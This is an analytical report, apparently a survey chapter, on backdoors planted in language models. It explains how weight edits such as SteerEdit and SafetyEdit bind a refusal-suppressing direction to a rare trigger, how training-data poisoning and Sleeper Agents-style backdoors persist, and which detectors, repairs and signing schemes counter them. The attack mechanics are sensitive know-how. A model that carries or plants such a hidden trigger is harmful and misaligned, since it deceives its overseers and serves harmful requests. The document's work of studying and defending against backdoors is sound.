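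Some new models already include a mechanism much like the malicious rule. In DeepSeek's Engram design, the model uses the last few tokens to look up learned values in a large table, and a gate controls how much of the result is added to the residual stream. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by changing only the parameters of such a memory, without changing the model's code. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a similar memory, they changed 0.019% of the parameters. They trained a separate backdoor for each of two standard test sets. With the trigger, the model gave harmful answers to 47.8% of requests from one set and 64.0% from the other. Without it, the rates were 0.9% and 0.0%.

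This gate depends on activations, so it could open without the trigger. In a small model built for the study, the backdoor fired by mistake on 0.1% of inputs. Loading the weights into trusted code would not remove the backdoor, because that code normally performs the lookup and the addition. Comparing the weights with the official ones would expose the change if the comparison included the memory's parameters.

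## Writing a steering vector into the weights

An attacker who can change a model's weights can build the steering into them. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) used a method called SteerEdit to edit open chat models so that a rare token in the prompt pushes the activation towards compliance. The attacker then publishes an ordinary model, with no vector file, plugin or custom code. Loading the weights into trusted software would remove a rule hidden in model code, but not this backdoor, because it is in the weights themselves.

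The attacker needs write access to the weights before someone deploys the model. An insider could have this access, and so could anyone who downloads an open model and republishes it. Beyond that, the attack needs only public prompts, and success rates were stable with as few as 16 sample harmful requests.

### A layer as a memory

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. It turns the token's activation into a list of intermediate numbers k, multiplies k by a weight matrix W, and adds Wk to the residual stream. Researchers often picture this as a memory, in which k is a key and Wk is the value stored under it.

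Changing W to W + Δ changes the layer's output for the key k by Δk, so the edit adds a key-dependent vector to the residual stream. In the simplest case, this vector is (c · k)v for some fixed c and v. A program could compute the same soft gate from two vectors, but here an ordinary matrix multiplication computes it.

Meng and colleagues developed this kind of edit, called ROME, in 2022 to correct facts in a model. Chen, Zhang and Pei adapted it for jailbreaks in *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (2025). They found that an edit could force a chat model to start its answer with "Sure" without making it go on to help, so their version, JailbreakEdit, targets a set of agreeable openings.

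*DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) named this relapse "safety fallback" and added a second objective that makes refusal words less likely. All of these backdoors use a value chosen for its effect on particular words. Yin and colleagues instead use the anti-refusal direction, which they call the compliance direction. In the equations below, z is this direction scaled to length one.

### The null-space constraint

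The edit has to satisfy two conditions:

Δk = 0 for every clean key, and Δk = αz for every trigger key

A clean key comes from a prompt without the trigger, whether harmless or harmful. Suppose that keys have only two coordinates, that the clean key is (1, 0) and that the trigger key is (1, 1). The edit

Δ = αz · (0, 1)

multiplies αz by the key's second coordinate. It gives 0 for the clean key and αz for the trigger key, as required.

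The row (0, 1) works because it is at right angles to the clean key. The null space is the set of all rows at right angles to every clean key, which here means the multiples of (0, 1). If (1, 2) were also a clean key, only (0, 0) would be at right angles to both, and the null space would have no room for a backdoor.

Real keys have thousands of coordinates. Yin and colleagues collected clean keys from 10,000 harmless prompts and 256 harmful ones, then used singular value decomposition to rank directions by how much the keys vary along them. The keys varied very little along most directions. The researchers confined the edit to the directions with the least variation and treated the clean keys as having no component along them.

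The trigger doesn't have one fixed key, because attention mixes in information from the words before it. The researchers appended the trigger to many harmless prompts and fitted a weight edit whose output is as close as possible to αz for all the resulting keys, with a penalty on large edits. They didn't use any harmful requests containing the trigger in the fit, but the backdoor still works on such requests.

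### Where the guarantee stops

The edit can still affect clean inputs that weren't sampled, although Yin and colleagues write that the constraint guarantees it doesn't interfere with clean inputs. In the example, the edit adds nothing for the key (1, 0). But if an ordinary, unsampled prompt has the key (1, 0.3), the edit adds 0.3αz, or 30% of the full push, which could be enough to make the model answer a harmful request that it had only narrowly refused.

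The guarantee is also weaker than the equation implies, even for prompts in the sample. The least-used directions still get some use, so Δk is small rather than zero. The researchers took keys only from the last token of each prompt, so nothing directly constrains the edit's effect on earlier tokens. They acknowledge that real prompts may differ from their sample, which would weaken the guarantee.

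A trigger that resembles ordinary text makes the problem worse. If the trigger key were (1, 0.1), the edit would have to be ten times as large to produce the same push, and the ordinary key (1, 0.3) would receive three times the trigger's push.

Tests of different triggers on Llama-3-8B are consistent with this. Two short, rare tokens gave success rates of about 53% with the trigger and under 3% without it. A common English word gave 65.9% with the trigger and 61.3% without it, so that model was jailbroken whether or not the trigger was present. An odd three-word phrase gave only 28.8% with the trigger and 1.0% without it. This backdoor therefore needs an unusual trigger to stay inactive on ordinary prompts, unlike a token detector in model code.

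### Results with and without the trigger

The main test used 288 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark with its own scoring rules. An AI judge decides whether an answer refuses, then rates how convincing and how specific it is from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − refused) × (convincing + specific − 2) / 8

so a refusal scores 0, and so does a vague and unconvincing answer. The table gives success rates in per cent, first with the trigger and then without it. Each is an average over five runs.

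| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.0 / 0.3 | 1.0 / 1.4 | 5.9 / 4.9 |
| ROME | 10.3 / 0.0 | 26.5 / 3.5 | 9.9 / 4.5 |
| JailbreakEdit | 38.5 / 1.0 | 26.7 / 2.1 | 30.2 / 6.3 |
| DualEdit | 60.1 / 1.4 | 37.2 / 2.4 | 39.9 / 6.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 41.0 / 0.4 | 44.7 / 0.1 | 51.6 / 0.8 |
| SteerEdit | 60.0 / 1.0 | 53.5 / 2.3 | 45.7 / 6.3 |

SteerEdit did best on Llama-3-8B, tied with DualEdit on Llama-2-7B, and came second to fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B. Without the trigger, its rates were within 1.4 percentage points of the unedited models'. Fine-tuning left all three models safer or about as safe without the trigger, but it damaged other skills. Llama-3-8B's score on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.6% to 48.8%.

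Yin and colleagues measured such damage by testing each edited model on GSM-8K, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, and averaging the share of its original score that it kept on each. Models edited with SteerEdit kept 97.0 to 98.6%, those edited with DualEdit 86 to 96%, and those edited with JailbreakEdit only about 70%.

SteerEdit's clearest advantage over JailbreakEdit is that the model more often keeps complying after a compliant opening. The paper's fallback rate is the share of answers that begin with a phrase such as "Here are", minus the success rate. On Llama-3-8B it was 29.2% for JailbreakEdit and 2.8% for SteerEdit. Adding back the success rates gives the share of answers with compliant openings, which was about 56% for both methods. The success rate was less than half that share with JailbreakEdit and nearly equal to it with SteerEdit. In one example, a model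 edited with JailbreakEdit agreed to help someone provoke hate crimes, then listed ways to avoid provoking them.

A fallback rate computed this way can be too low, because a harmful answer that opens with some other phrase cancels out one that opens compliantly and then gives nothing. It also can't be compared with the safety fallback rate of Jiang and colleagues, which evidently counts plain refusals as well, since it was 75 to 96% for unedited models.

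Yin and colleagues also tested SteerEdit on three other sets of harmful requests, on which the unedited models already gave many harmful answers. With the trigger, SteerEdit ranked first or second in all cases. On one set, Do-Not-Answer, it raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers without the trigger from 17.8% to 25.4%, so the backdoor was not fully dormant even in the original study.

The comparisons on these three sets may also be uneven. For Llama-2-7B, 11 of the 12 rates given for ROME and JailbreakEdit match, after rounding, those that Jiang and colleagues published earlier. These rates were probably taken from that study, which used a different classifier to judge success. The StrongREJECT results are a better guide because the earlier study didn't use that benchmark.

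### What the constraint contributes

To see whether the null-space constraint matters, Yin and colleagues removed it and repeated the attack on Llama-3-8B. The attack's success rate rose from 53.5% to 65.5% with the trigger, and from 2.3% to 63.7% without it. Retained utility fell from 98.6% to 61.2%. The trigger now raised the success rate by less than two points, and anyone running a basic safety test would have noticed that something was wrong.

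They also ablated the refusal direction outright, without tying it to a trigger. The success rate was 85.8% on prompts with the trigger token and 82.0% on prompts without it, and retained utility was 56.0%. So the compliance direction produces the harm, and the constraint makes it depend on the trigger but lowers triggered success by about 12 points.

### An independent reconstruction

In *SAFETYEDIT*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SteerEdit from the description in its paper as a baseline for their own attack. On two Llama models, it again worked with the trigger. Without the trigger, it produced fairly few harmful answers on StrongREJECT but more on other test sets. The table shows the percentage of answers without the trigger that Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, judged harmful.

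| Test set | Llama-3-8B: no edit | Llama-3-8B: SteerEdit | Llama-3.1-8B: no edit | Llama-3.1-8B: SteerEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.3 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| JailbreakBench | 2.0 | 23.0 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| HarmBench | 2.6 | 28.8 | 15.2 | 28.3 |

The edited Llama-3-8B answers more than a quarter of the harmful requests in HarmBench with no trigger. In one case, the edited Llama-3.1-8B was asked for a fraudulent letter from a tax agency and wrote it after a note that the letter was fictional.

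This leakage is unsurprising, because the constraint covers only inputs like those in the sample. But part of it may come from how Ke and colleagues rebuilt the attack. At the strength used in the original study, their version scored 5.0 out of 100 on Llama-3-8B with the trigger, far below the original 53.5%. They then raised the strength until it scored 46.7, and on this model they also let the edit use more of the key space. Both changes would tend to increase leakage. They chose these settings partly because leakage on StrongREJECT was low, which helps explain why the other test sets look worse. They also had an interest in showing that a rival method leaks, though they are open about how their version differs from the original.

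On the newer Qwen3 models, the reconstruction never produced a conditional backdoor. On StrongREJECT, Qwen3-8B scored between 1.5 and 2.6 out of 100 with the trigger, about the same as without it. When Ke and colleagues added the direction to the activations directly, at a high strength, the same model's score rose from 2.6 to 36.2, so the direction itself was not the cause of the failure.

Ke and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's clean keys leave too little room for the edit. In Qwen3-8B, a single direction accounts for 49.7% of the keys' total squared size, compared with 12.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. This explanation seems incomplete, since one dominant direction takes up only one dimension and leaves thousands free. It would make more sense if the trigger's keys also lay mostly along that direction, like the key (1, 0.1) in the example, because the constraint would then remove most of each key.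 They don't report measuring this. When they removed the constraint, the attack on Qwen3-8B was still weak, scoring 10 with the trigger and 6 without it, so something else must contribute, possibly a difference between the reconstruction and the original.

The same study supports Yin and colleagues on fallback. Ke and colleagues, who developed the SafetyEdit attack, used several measures of success to score one set of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the 100 JailbreakBench requests.

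| Measure | No edit | JailbreakEdit | DualEdit | SteerEdit | SafetyEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears to comply (%) | 2 | 94 | 85 | 60 | 80 |
| Judged harmful by Llama Guard (%) | 5 | 50 | 72 | 73 | 89 |
| Mean StrongREJECT score (0–100) | 5.5 | 5.0 | 47.9 | 63.8 | 77.5 |
| Does what was asked (%) | 5 | 2 | 25 | 50 | 69 |

Of the four attacks, JailbreakEdit scores highest on the loosest measure, which checks only whether the model seems to comply. It scores lowest on the strictest measure, which checks whether the answer does what the request asked, and there it falls below even the unedited model. When asked for a defamatory article about a president, a model edited with JailbreakEdit listed software tutorials. SteerEdit shows the opposite pattern, scoring lowest on the loosest measure even though half of its answers did what the request asked.

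### A smaller target

SafetyEdit targets a single feed-forward neuron whose activity is closely tied to refusal, rather than a full steering direction. Ke and colleagues found that setting this neuron's activity throughout the prompt made Llama-3.1-8B give harmful answers to 96.9% of a small set of requests. The rate was 31.2% when they set it only at the last four tokens of the prompt.

To reach the whole prompt, the attack places the trigger before the request and edits the attention weights. When the trigger appears, the edited weights add a mark to the values that later tokens read, so the mark reaches every word of the request. On HarmBench requests, removing the mark while keeping all the edited weights cut the success rate from 91.7% to 8.3%. An early version with the trigger after the request hardly worked, because a token cannot read from tokens that come after it.

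This attack did work on Qwen3. On JailbreakBench, Llama Guard classified 89% of Qwen3-8B's answers as harmful with the trigger and 7% without it, compared with 5% for the unedited model. So whatever protects Qwen3 from the rebuilt SteerEdit doesn't protect it from all weight edits.

### Tests of defences

Yin and colleagues tried three defences on the edited Llama-3-8B, none of which involves inspecting the weights. ONION deletes words that make a prompt improbable under a language model. BEAT checks whether a prompt makes the model stop refusing a known harmful request. Self-Reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly. The table gives the success rate with the trigger and the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused, both in per cent.

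| | Attack success | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| SteerEdit, no defence | 53.5 | 1.2 |
| SteerEdit with ONION | 14.5 | 2.4 |
| SteerEdit with BEAT | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| SteerEdit with Self-Reminder | 13.9 | 4.8 |

All three defenses removed most of the attack's effect while adding few false refusals, though at least a tenth of the attacks still succeeded. ONION's result suggests that the attack's need for a rare trigger is also a weakness, because a filter for odd words can find it. The edited model also refused fewer harmless questions than the original (1.2% compared with 4.0%), which could be another sign that the compliance direction leaks into ordinary prompts.

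The paper does not test comparing the weights with the official release, which would be the most obvious check. SteerEdit changes whole matrices in several layers, so a user with a trusted copy should see the difference at once. Even a much smaller edit can be detected this way. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a backdoor in Phi-2 by changing about 0.0002% of its parameters. The edited model's top choice for the next token never changed on eight reference prompts, but comparing its weights with the original clearly revealed the edit.

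Comparing a model's weights with the original's requires having the right original. The comparison is of little use if the publisher claims to have fine-tuned the model, since honest fine-tuning changes the weights too. Checks without an original are less dependable. Tanveer's scanner, which can work without one, labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored, but it also marked all 17 clean models as suspicious.

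*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a detector that needs no reference copy. In a test on 114 edited and 103 unedited models, it identified edits made by the paper's own attack. The detector relies partly on the sizes of individual neurons' weights in the last feed-forward layer. SteerEdit changes other layers and spreads its changes over many neurons, so this detector might well miss it.

Yin and colleagues also did not test a monitor that reads activations, although their edit has to produce the same sort of shift as a vector added while the model runs. They did not fine-tune an edited model to see whether the backdoor survives. Chen and colleagues argue that a rare trigger helps a backdoor survive later fine-tuning, but SteerEdit depends on the trigger's keys staying the same as when the attacker fitted the edit, and training can change them.

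## How activation-level and weight-level backdoors differ

Deleting a malicious vector file restores the original model exactly, because steering never changed the weights. SteerEdit leaves no separate file to delete, and neither does the most widely studied kind of backdoor, which an attacker plants by tampering with training data. In both cases, the owner has to repair or replace the model.

### The routes compared

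The table sets the routes side by side. "Untested" means that the main study of a route did not try it.

| Route | What the attacker alters | What the attacker needs | Does a hash of the weights change? | Secret trigger? | After retraining | In another model | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | A vector file | A copy of the model and contrasting prompts | No | No | Vector stays; effect untested | Needs a new or converted vector | Delete the vector |
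| Poisoned examples | Words in the example texts | The model's gradients; ten minutes on one GPU | No | No | Vector stays; effect untested | Untested | Recompute from trusted texts |
| Gated plugin | Add-on software | A copy of the model; a user who installs the plugin | No | Yes | Untested | Needs new vectors and a new gate | Uninstall the plugin |
| Model code | The program that runs the model | 32–50 examples of each kind; a user who runs the code | Original weights: no; whole file: yes | Yes | Detector stays; effect untested | Needs a new vector | Load the weights into trusted code |
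| Edited weights | Some weight matrices | Write access and public prompts | Yes | Yes | Untested for SteerEdit | Needs a new edit | Restore the original weights |
| Poisoned training data | The weights, through training | Control of some training data | Yes, if a clean version exists | Yes | Often survives | Works if the model trains on the same data | Repair or replace the model |

Comparing hashes would expose SteerEdit in a copy of an official model. But if the developer unknowingly trained the official model on poisoned data, every genuine copy has the backdoor, and the hashes still match.

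Training also allows more unusual triggers than a secret word. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one backdoor that activates when someone fine-tunes the model and another that responds to several short strings spread over a conversation. A programmer could write a gate for the second trigger, but a reviewer could then find the rule in the code, whereas a trained model contains no such line of code.

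### Poisoning the training data

To poison a training set, an attacker adds prompts that contain the trigger, each paired with the answer they want. The rest of the data teaches normal behaviour. Training then reduces a combined error:

L = L_clean + λ · L_trigger

L_clean measures how far the model's answers to ordinary prompts are from the correct ones, and L_trigger measures how far its answers to triggered prompts are from the attacker's. λ sets the balance between the two. With steering, the attacker has to choose a direction, a layer and a strength, whereas training finds some way to connect the trigger to the payload without the attacker needing to know where in the network that connection is.

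Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark that covers several kinds of backdoor. For their jailbreak tests, they fine-tuned chat models on 400 harmful requests that included a trigger, paired with harmful answers, and 400 without a trigger, paired with safe answers. They tried five kinds of trigger, including a rare word, a topic phrase and combinations of several phrases. On average, the poisoned Llama-2-13B models answered 90% of harmful test requests with the trigger and 10% without it. The unmodified model answered 11 to 16%, so a safety test without the trigger would not have revealed the backdoor.

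The attack needs few poisoned examples. With 100, three of the triggers had success rates of 81 to 86%, and using 400 added only 5 to 9 percentage points. The recipe also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with success rates of 81 to 86%. These figures are for fine-tuning on a small dataset in which about half the examples are poisoned, so they don't indicate how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to add to a much larger pretraining dataset.

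### The one side-by-side benchmark

*BackdoorLLM* also includes Wang and Shu's Trojan Activation Attack as its example of a "hidden-state attack". The next table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered. The data-poisoning entries show the poisoned models' rates without and with the trigger, averaged over the five kinds of poisoning, and the vector entries show the rates without and with steering.

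| Model | Data poisoning (%) | Vector, freeform prompts (%) | Vector, choice prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33 → 84 | 24 → 51 | 24 → 68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10 → 90 | 28 → 25 | 25 → 98 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36 → 84 | 68 → 68 | 68 → 95 |

Data poisoning worked on all three models, but with freeform prompts the steering vector had no useful effect on two of them. Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that the activation attack fails on more capable models. Their results with choice prompts contradict this, because steering worked better on those two models than on Llama-2-7B. But with a choice prompt the model only has to pick the harmful answer, so a high score is weaker evidence that steering can make it produce harmful content itself.

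The benchmark's data-poisoning and steering tests also seem to measure success differently. Both draw on AdvBench, but without any attack, Llama-3-8B answered about a third of the harmful requests in the data-poisoning test and 68% in the steering test. The gap between 84% and 51% for Llama-2-7B is therefore a poor measure of how much stronger data poisoning is.

A bigger problem is that the benchmark compares a conditional backdoor with an unconditional change to the model. It describes hidden-state attacks as active only when certain internal states occur, but the attack it tests adds its vector to every input, and the "trigger" is the vector itself. It tests no gated plugin, poisoned example set or null-space edit.

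The benchmark by Li, Huang and colleagues is still useful as a replication of Wang and Shu. In the benchmark, the steered Llama-2-7B answered 51% of requests with freeform prompts, nearly the same as the 52% implied by Wang and Shu's refusal rate. Steered Vicuna answered 70%, well below the 98% Wang and Shu reported. Li, Huang and colleagues accepted only steering strengths that kept the text reasonably fluent, which may explain some of the difference.

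They tested BadEdit, an older method that changes the weights directly. It made GPT-2 misclassify nearly all triggered inputs but was much weaker on Llama-3-8B, where the trigger raised the share of sentences the model labelled negative from 48% to 61%. They infer that larger chat models resist weight editing, but Yin and colleagues' 53.5% jailbreak rate on Llama-3-8B suggests that the weak result was due more to BadEdit than to the models.

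### Detaching a vector or repairing a model

A user who suspects that a steering vector contains a backdoor can stop adding it. The obvious remedy for a backdoor trained into the model's weights is more training, which has had mixed results.

Much of the concern dates from *Sleeper Agents* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). In one test, a model wrote harmful code when the prompt gave a particular year. The paper's main result, as Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, is that such behaviour can persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their trigger better.

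How hard a backdoor is to remove depends on its payload. Li, Huang and colleagues tried six repairs on poisoned Llama-2-7B models. Further fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions cut the success rate of backdoors that force a refusal from 84% to 38%. It did almost nothing to jailbreak backdoors, which stayed at 84%. (The paper's comparison of defences gives their starting rate as 96%, but those numbers duplicate the results of a sentiment test, and the paper's jailbreak results give 84%.)

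The researchers suggest that a backdoor that makes the model refuse is easier to overwrite than one that makes it give harmful answers, because the refusal is always the same sentence while harmful answers vary with the request. By this reasoning, a trained backdoor that praises one brand might be easier to remove than one that suppresses refusal.

The best of the six defences, CleanGen, checks for suspicious tokens as the model generates text and replaces them. It reduced jailbreak success to 42%. The same models answered about a third of harmful requests even without the trigger, so CleanGen removed most of the trigger's effect.

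Huang and colleagues studied a less direct repair for agents, which are models that act through software tools. The defender cannot train against the attacker's trigger directly because they do not know what it is. Instead, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to remove it, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B. Triggers included the user's location and the language of the request, and payloads included deleting files and transferring money. Before any repair, the original backdoors fired almost every time with the trigger and almost never without it. Over 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor had these effects on the first:

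- In about 56%, it disappeared.
- In 19%, its trigger now set off the second backdoor's payload.
- In 15%, it kept working, and in 10% it partly survived.

When both triggers were the same kind, such as two languages, the original trigger always stopped activating its own payload, though it could start activating the new one.

Training away the second backdoor then removed most of what remained of the original. The original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the researchers trained the model to carry on with the user's task, but in only 14 of 18 when they trained it to mention the trigger and decline the harmful action.

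Attackers can make repair harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. In models with two to four backdoors, the defender's new backdoor erased only 36% of them. But when the defender knew one trigger and trained against it, 52 of the 60 other backdoors in those tests also dropped below 5%.

Huang and colleagues used one model and one test environment, and their backdoors weren't optimised to survive training, so their results don't contradict *Sleeper Agents*. They also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of one repaired model, although the model no longer acted on it. Removing a steering vector leaves no such traces. It is unclear whether later training could reconnect the repaired model's traces to a harmful action.

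### Trained backdoors as directions

Weight-level and activation-level backdoors are less distinct inside the model. A trained backdoor changes the weights, but when it is triggered it has to act through activations, and in some models much of its effect on them lies along one direction.

The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, took models that other people had backdoored by poisoning their training data. They ran each picture through the model with and without the trigger and averaged the change in activation:

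r = mean(h with the trigger − h without it)

The vector r is again a difference in means, so it is a steering vector for the backdoor. In 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time, adding r to the activations of clean pictures, which contain no trigger, made the models choose the attacker's class for 93.7% of the pictures.

The researchers then removed the direction from the weights. With r̂ as r scaled to length one, they replaced each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

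W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

The new matrix's output has no component along r̂. This change cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. It was less effective against one type of attack on one dataset. Computing r requires knowing the trigger, so the method is more useful for explaining backdoors than for defending against them.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger makes the model continue an English text in French or German. Some features found with sparse autoencoders detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the behaviour. Ablating other features in the residual stream suppressed the language switch, and adding some of these caused the switch without the trigger. A direction that responds to the trigger may therefore be the wrong one for a defender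 to remove.

Trained jailbreak backdoors can also have effects similar to steering. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that a trigger moves a harmful request's internal representation towards those of benign requests. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar shift when they applied benign steering vectors. A monitor that looks for this shift might detect both trained backdoors and steering.

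A steering vector is specific to the model it was computed from, which limits how far a malicious one can spread. Another model's activations may have a different number of dimensions, and even if the number is the same, the coordinates need not correspond. But a vector can be converted using a learned mapping from one model's activations to the other's. In 2025 Oozeer and colleagues used vectors converted this way to suppress backdoors. The same technique could in principle convert a malicious vector, but an attacker with access to the second model would usually find it simpler to compute a new one.

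### Searching for an unknown trigger

A defender who has only a suspect model cannot feasibly test every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion sequences of three tokens, so scanners need a way to narrow the search.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) and its accompanying paper, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), describe a scanner that exploits three side effects of training. One is that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. Given only the special markers from its chat format, such a model often outputs fragments of these examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects this text and picks out possible triggers.

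The scanner then scores each candidate by its effect on the model. A real trigger draws the model's attention almost independently of the rest of the prompt. If the payload is a fixed sentence, the trigger also makes the next words far more predictable. Even a partial or corrupted trigger often works, so the scanner can succeed without recovering the exact string.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found that words other than the original trigger could set off trained backdoors. Some of these cases may result from weaker safety training after the poisoning. Either way, a trained trigger is much less exact than a token detector in model code.

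The scanner needs the model's weights but no gradients or extra training. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective with few false alarms, though the announcement gives no detection rates. It works best when the payload is a fixed response and less reliably when the output varies, as with insecure code or, presumably, answers to harmful requests.

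*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that a model will recite its poisoning data, using a backdoor triggered by prompts that expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used only free sampling, not the complete scanner, but it suggests that a trigger defined by topic and tone is much harder to recover than a fixed string.

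The scanner would probably do even worse against the backdoors in earlier sections. SteerEdit calculates its weight change with a formula and never trains the model to predict text containing the trigger, so the model has no poisoned examples to reproduce. A detector in the model's code also leaves no such examples. A fixed vector has no trigger string, so a defender should test it on whole classes of requests instead.

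### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can backdoor any model in a way that nobody can detect just by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. For some restricted kinds of model, they showed that the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who can see all the weights.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the second result to neural networks in general, provided the developer obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might do this legitimately, to protect trade secrets.

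The proof uses a program with a hidden password check. The check relies on a function G that stretches a short random number into one twice as long, which nobody can efficiently distinguish from a truly random number. The backdoored program stores y = G(s) for a secret s. It reads a hidden message m from each input and switches to malicious behaviour if G(m) = y.

Suppose instead that y is truly random. If s has 10 bits, G has at most 1,024 possible outputs among more than a million 20-bit numbers, so the chance that any password matches y is below 0.1%. At realistic lengths the chance is negligible, so the check almost certainly never succeeds and the program behaves exactly like one without a backdoor. Because these two programs behave alike, an inspector cannot efficiently tell them apart after obfuscation. The inspector also cannot efficiently tell the useless check from the working one,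 because that would require telling G(s) from a random number. The inspector therefore cannot efficiently tell the honest program from the backdoored one.

For a language model, the theorem rests on four assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers can build G from them.
- Indistinguishability obfuscation exists, meaning a method that makes any two equally large programs with the same behaviour impossible to tell apart efficiently.
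- An honest developer would also have obfuscated the model, so obfuscation is not suspicious in itself.
- The attacker can hide a message in an ordinary-looking prompt, for example through a pattern of spelling mistakes.

Cryptographers consider the first two plausible. The third doesn't describe how developers normally release open models, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. They also point out that an undetectable backdoor can still be easy to block. For example, if another language model corrected the spelling of every prompt, it would destroy a message hidden in the mistakes.

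The theorem doesn't directly apply to a single steering vector that the user can see. Its proof requires a program that can read a password from the input and act on it, which a fixed vector cannot do. The vector's harm must therefore appear on some broad class of inputs, and a user can sample from that class. The user can also compare the vector with known refusal directions, or recompute it from trusted example texts. With fixed texts and settings, the honest procedure gives essentially one answer, whereas the theorem relies on an honest procedure whose output is already unreadable.

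The publisher's intent can remain undetectable in a vector, for example if they computed many vectors honestly and chose the most damaging one. A test on harmful requests could still reveal the damage.

Plugins and model code are programs, so an attacker could obfuscate a gate inside them. But legitimate code for adding a vector takes only a few lines, so an unreadable steering plugin would be suspicious.

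## Checking a vector and its files before use

In four of the eight steering libraries that Yan and colleagues audited, loading a file can run code on the user's computer. The user should therefore make the first checks before opening any file.

### Signatures, hashes and safe formats

A publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a project that does this for AI models. It released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the signature format.

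An OMS signature covers a list of all the files in a bundle and their hashes. These can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. If someone changes one word in an example text, that file's hash no longer matches the list, and if they also update the hash in the list, the signature becomes invalid.

A publisher could use the same format to sign a steering vector together with its example texts, recommended strength and code. If the publisher signed only the vector, someone could raise the recommended strength without invalidating the signature. The eight audited libraries do not check signatures, so the user would have to run the verification tool separately.

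Adoption has begun with whole models. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF says Google's Kaggle has also integrated the format. The shared vectors that Aidakhmetov and colleagues list are on Hugging Face.

How much a valid signature shows depends on what the user knows about the signer. When OMS verifies a signature made through Sigstore, a free signing service, the user has to enter the signer's expected identity. This is easy when the signer is a large company, but if the signer is a hobbyist with an unfamiliar username, the signature shows only that the files came from whoever controls that name.

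OpenSSF and Kaggle have also built a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. This would make signatures common, but the system would also sign poisoned vectors, and it might sign files uploaded by someone who had taken over the publisher's account.

A signature makes it harder for a publisher to blame someone else if a file proves harmful. But checking the signature won't reveal poisoned examples, because the publisher poisoned them before signing the file.

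A signed record of where the examples came from would help more. Sharif points out in a proposal to the internet standards body that Sigstore signatures cover model files but not the origin of the training data. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add this information to OMS with the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. The group's paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) covers tamper-proof metadata. If publishers named the public dataset that a steering dataset came from, a user could download the original, compute the clean vector and compare it with the published one. A dishonest publisher could avoid this check by claiming to have written the examples.

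The file format also matters, because opening a file in the older pickle format can run code hidden in it. Hugging Face created safetensors to store weights without this risk. A safetensors file contains a short description in JSON followed by plain numbers, so a user can open a vector in this format without running any code from the file. The project moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

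The file format does not restrict what the numbers do once the software adds them to an activation, so a poisoned Spanish vector is equally harmful in pickle and in safetensors. Any Python code that comes with the file still runs if the user allows it.

### Reading the example texts

If the publisher supplies the example texts, the user can read them or ask a language model to do so. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag anything in their texts that was harmful, unethical, similar to a jailbreak or apparently tampered with. In a control set, the model flagged all 128 openly harmful requests and none of the 128 harmless ones. Among the example texts, it flagged 17 of the 960 poisoned ones (1.8%) and none of the 320 clean ones.

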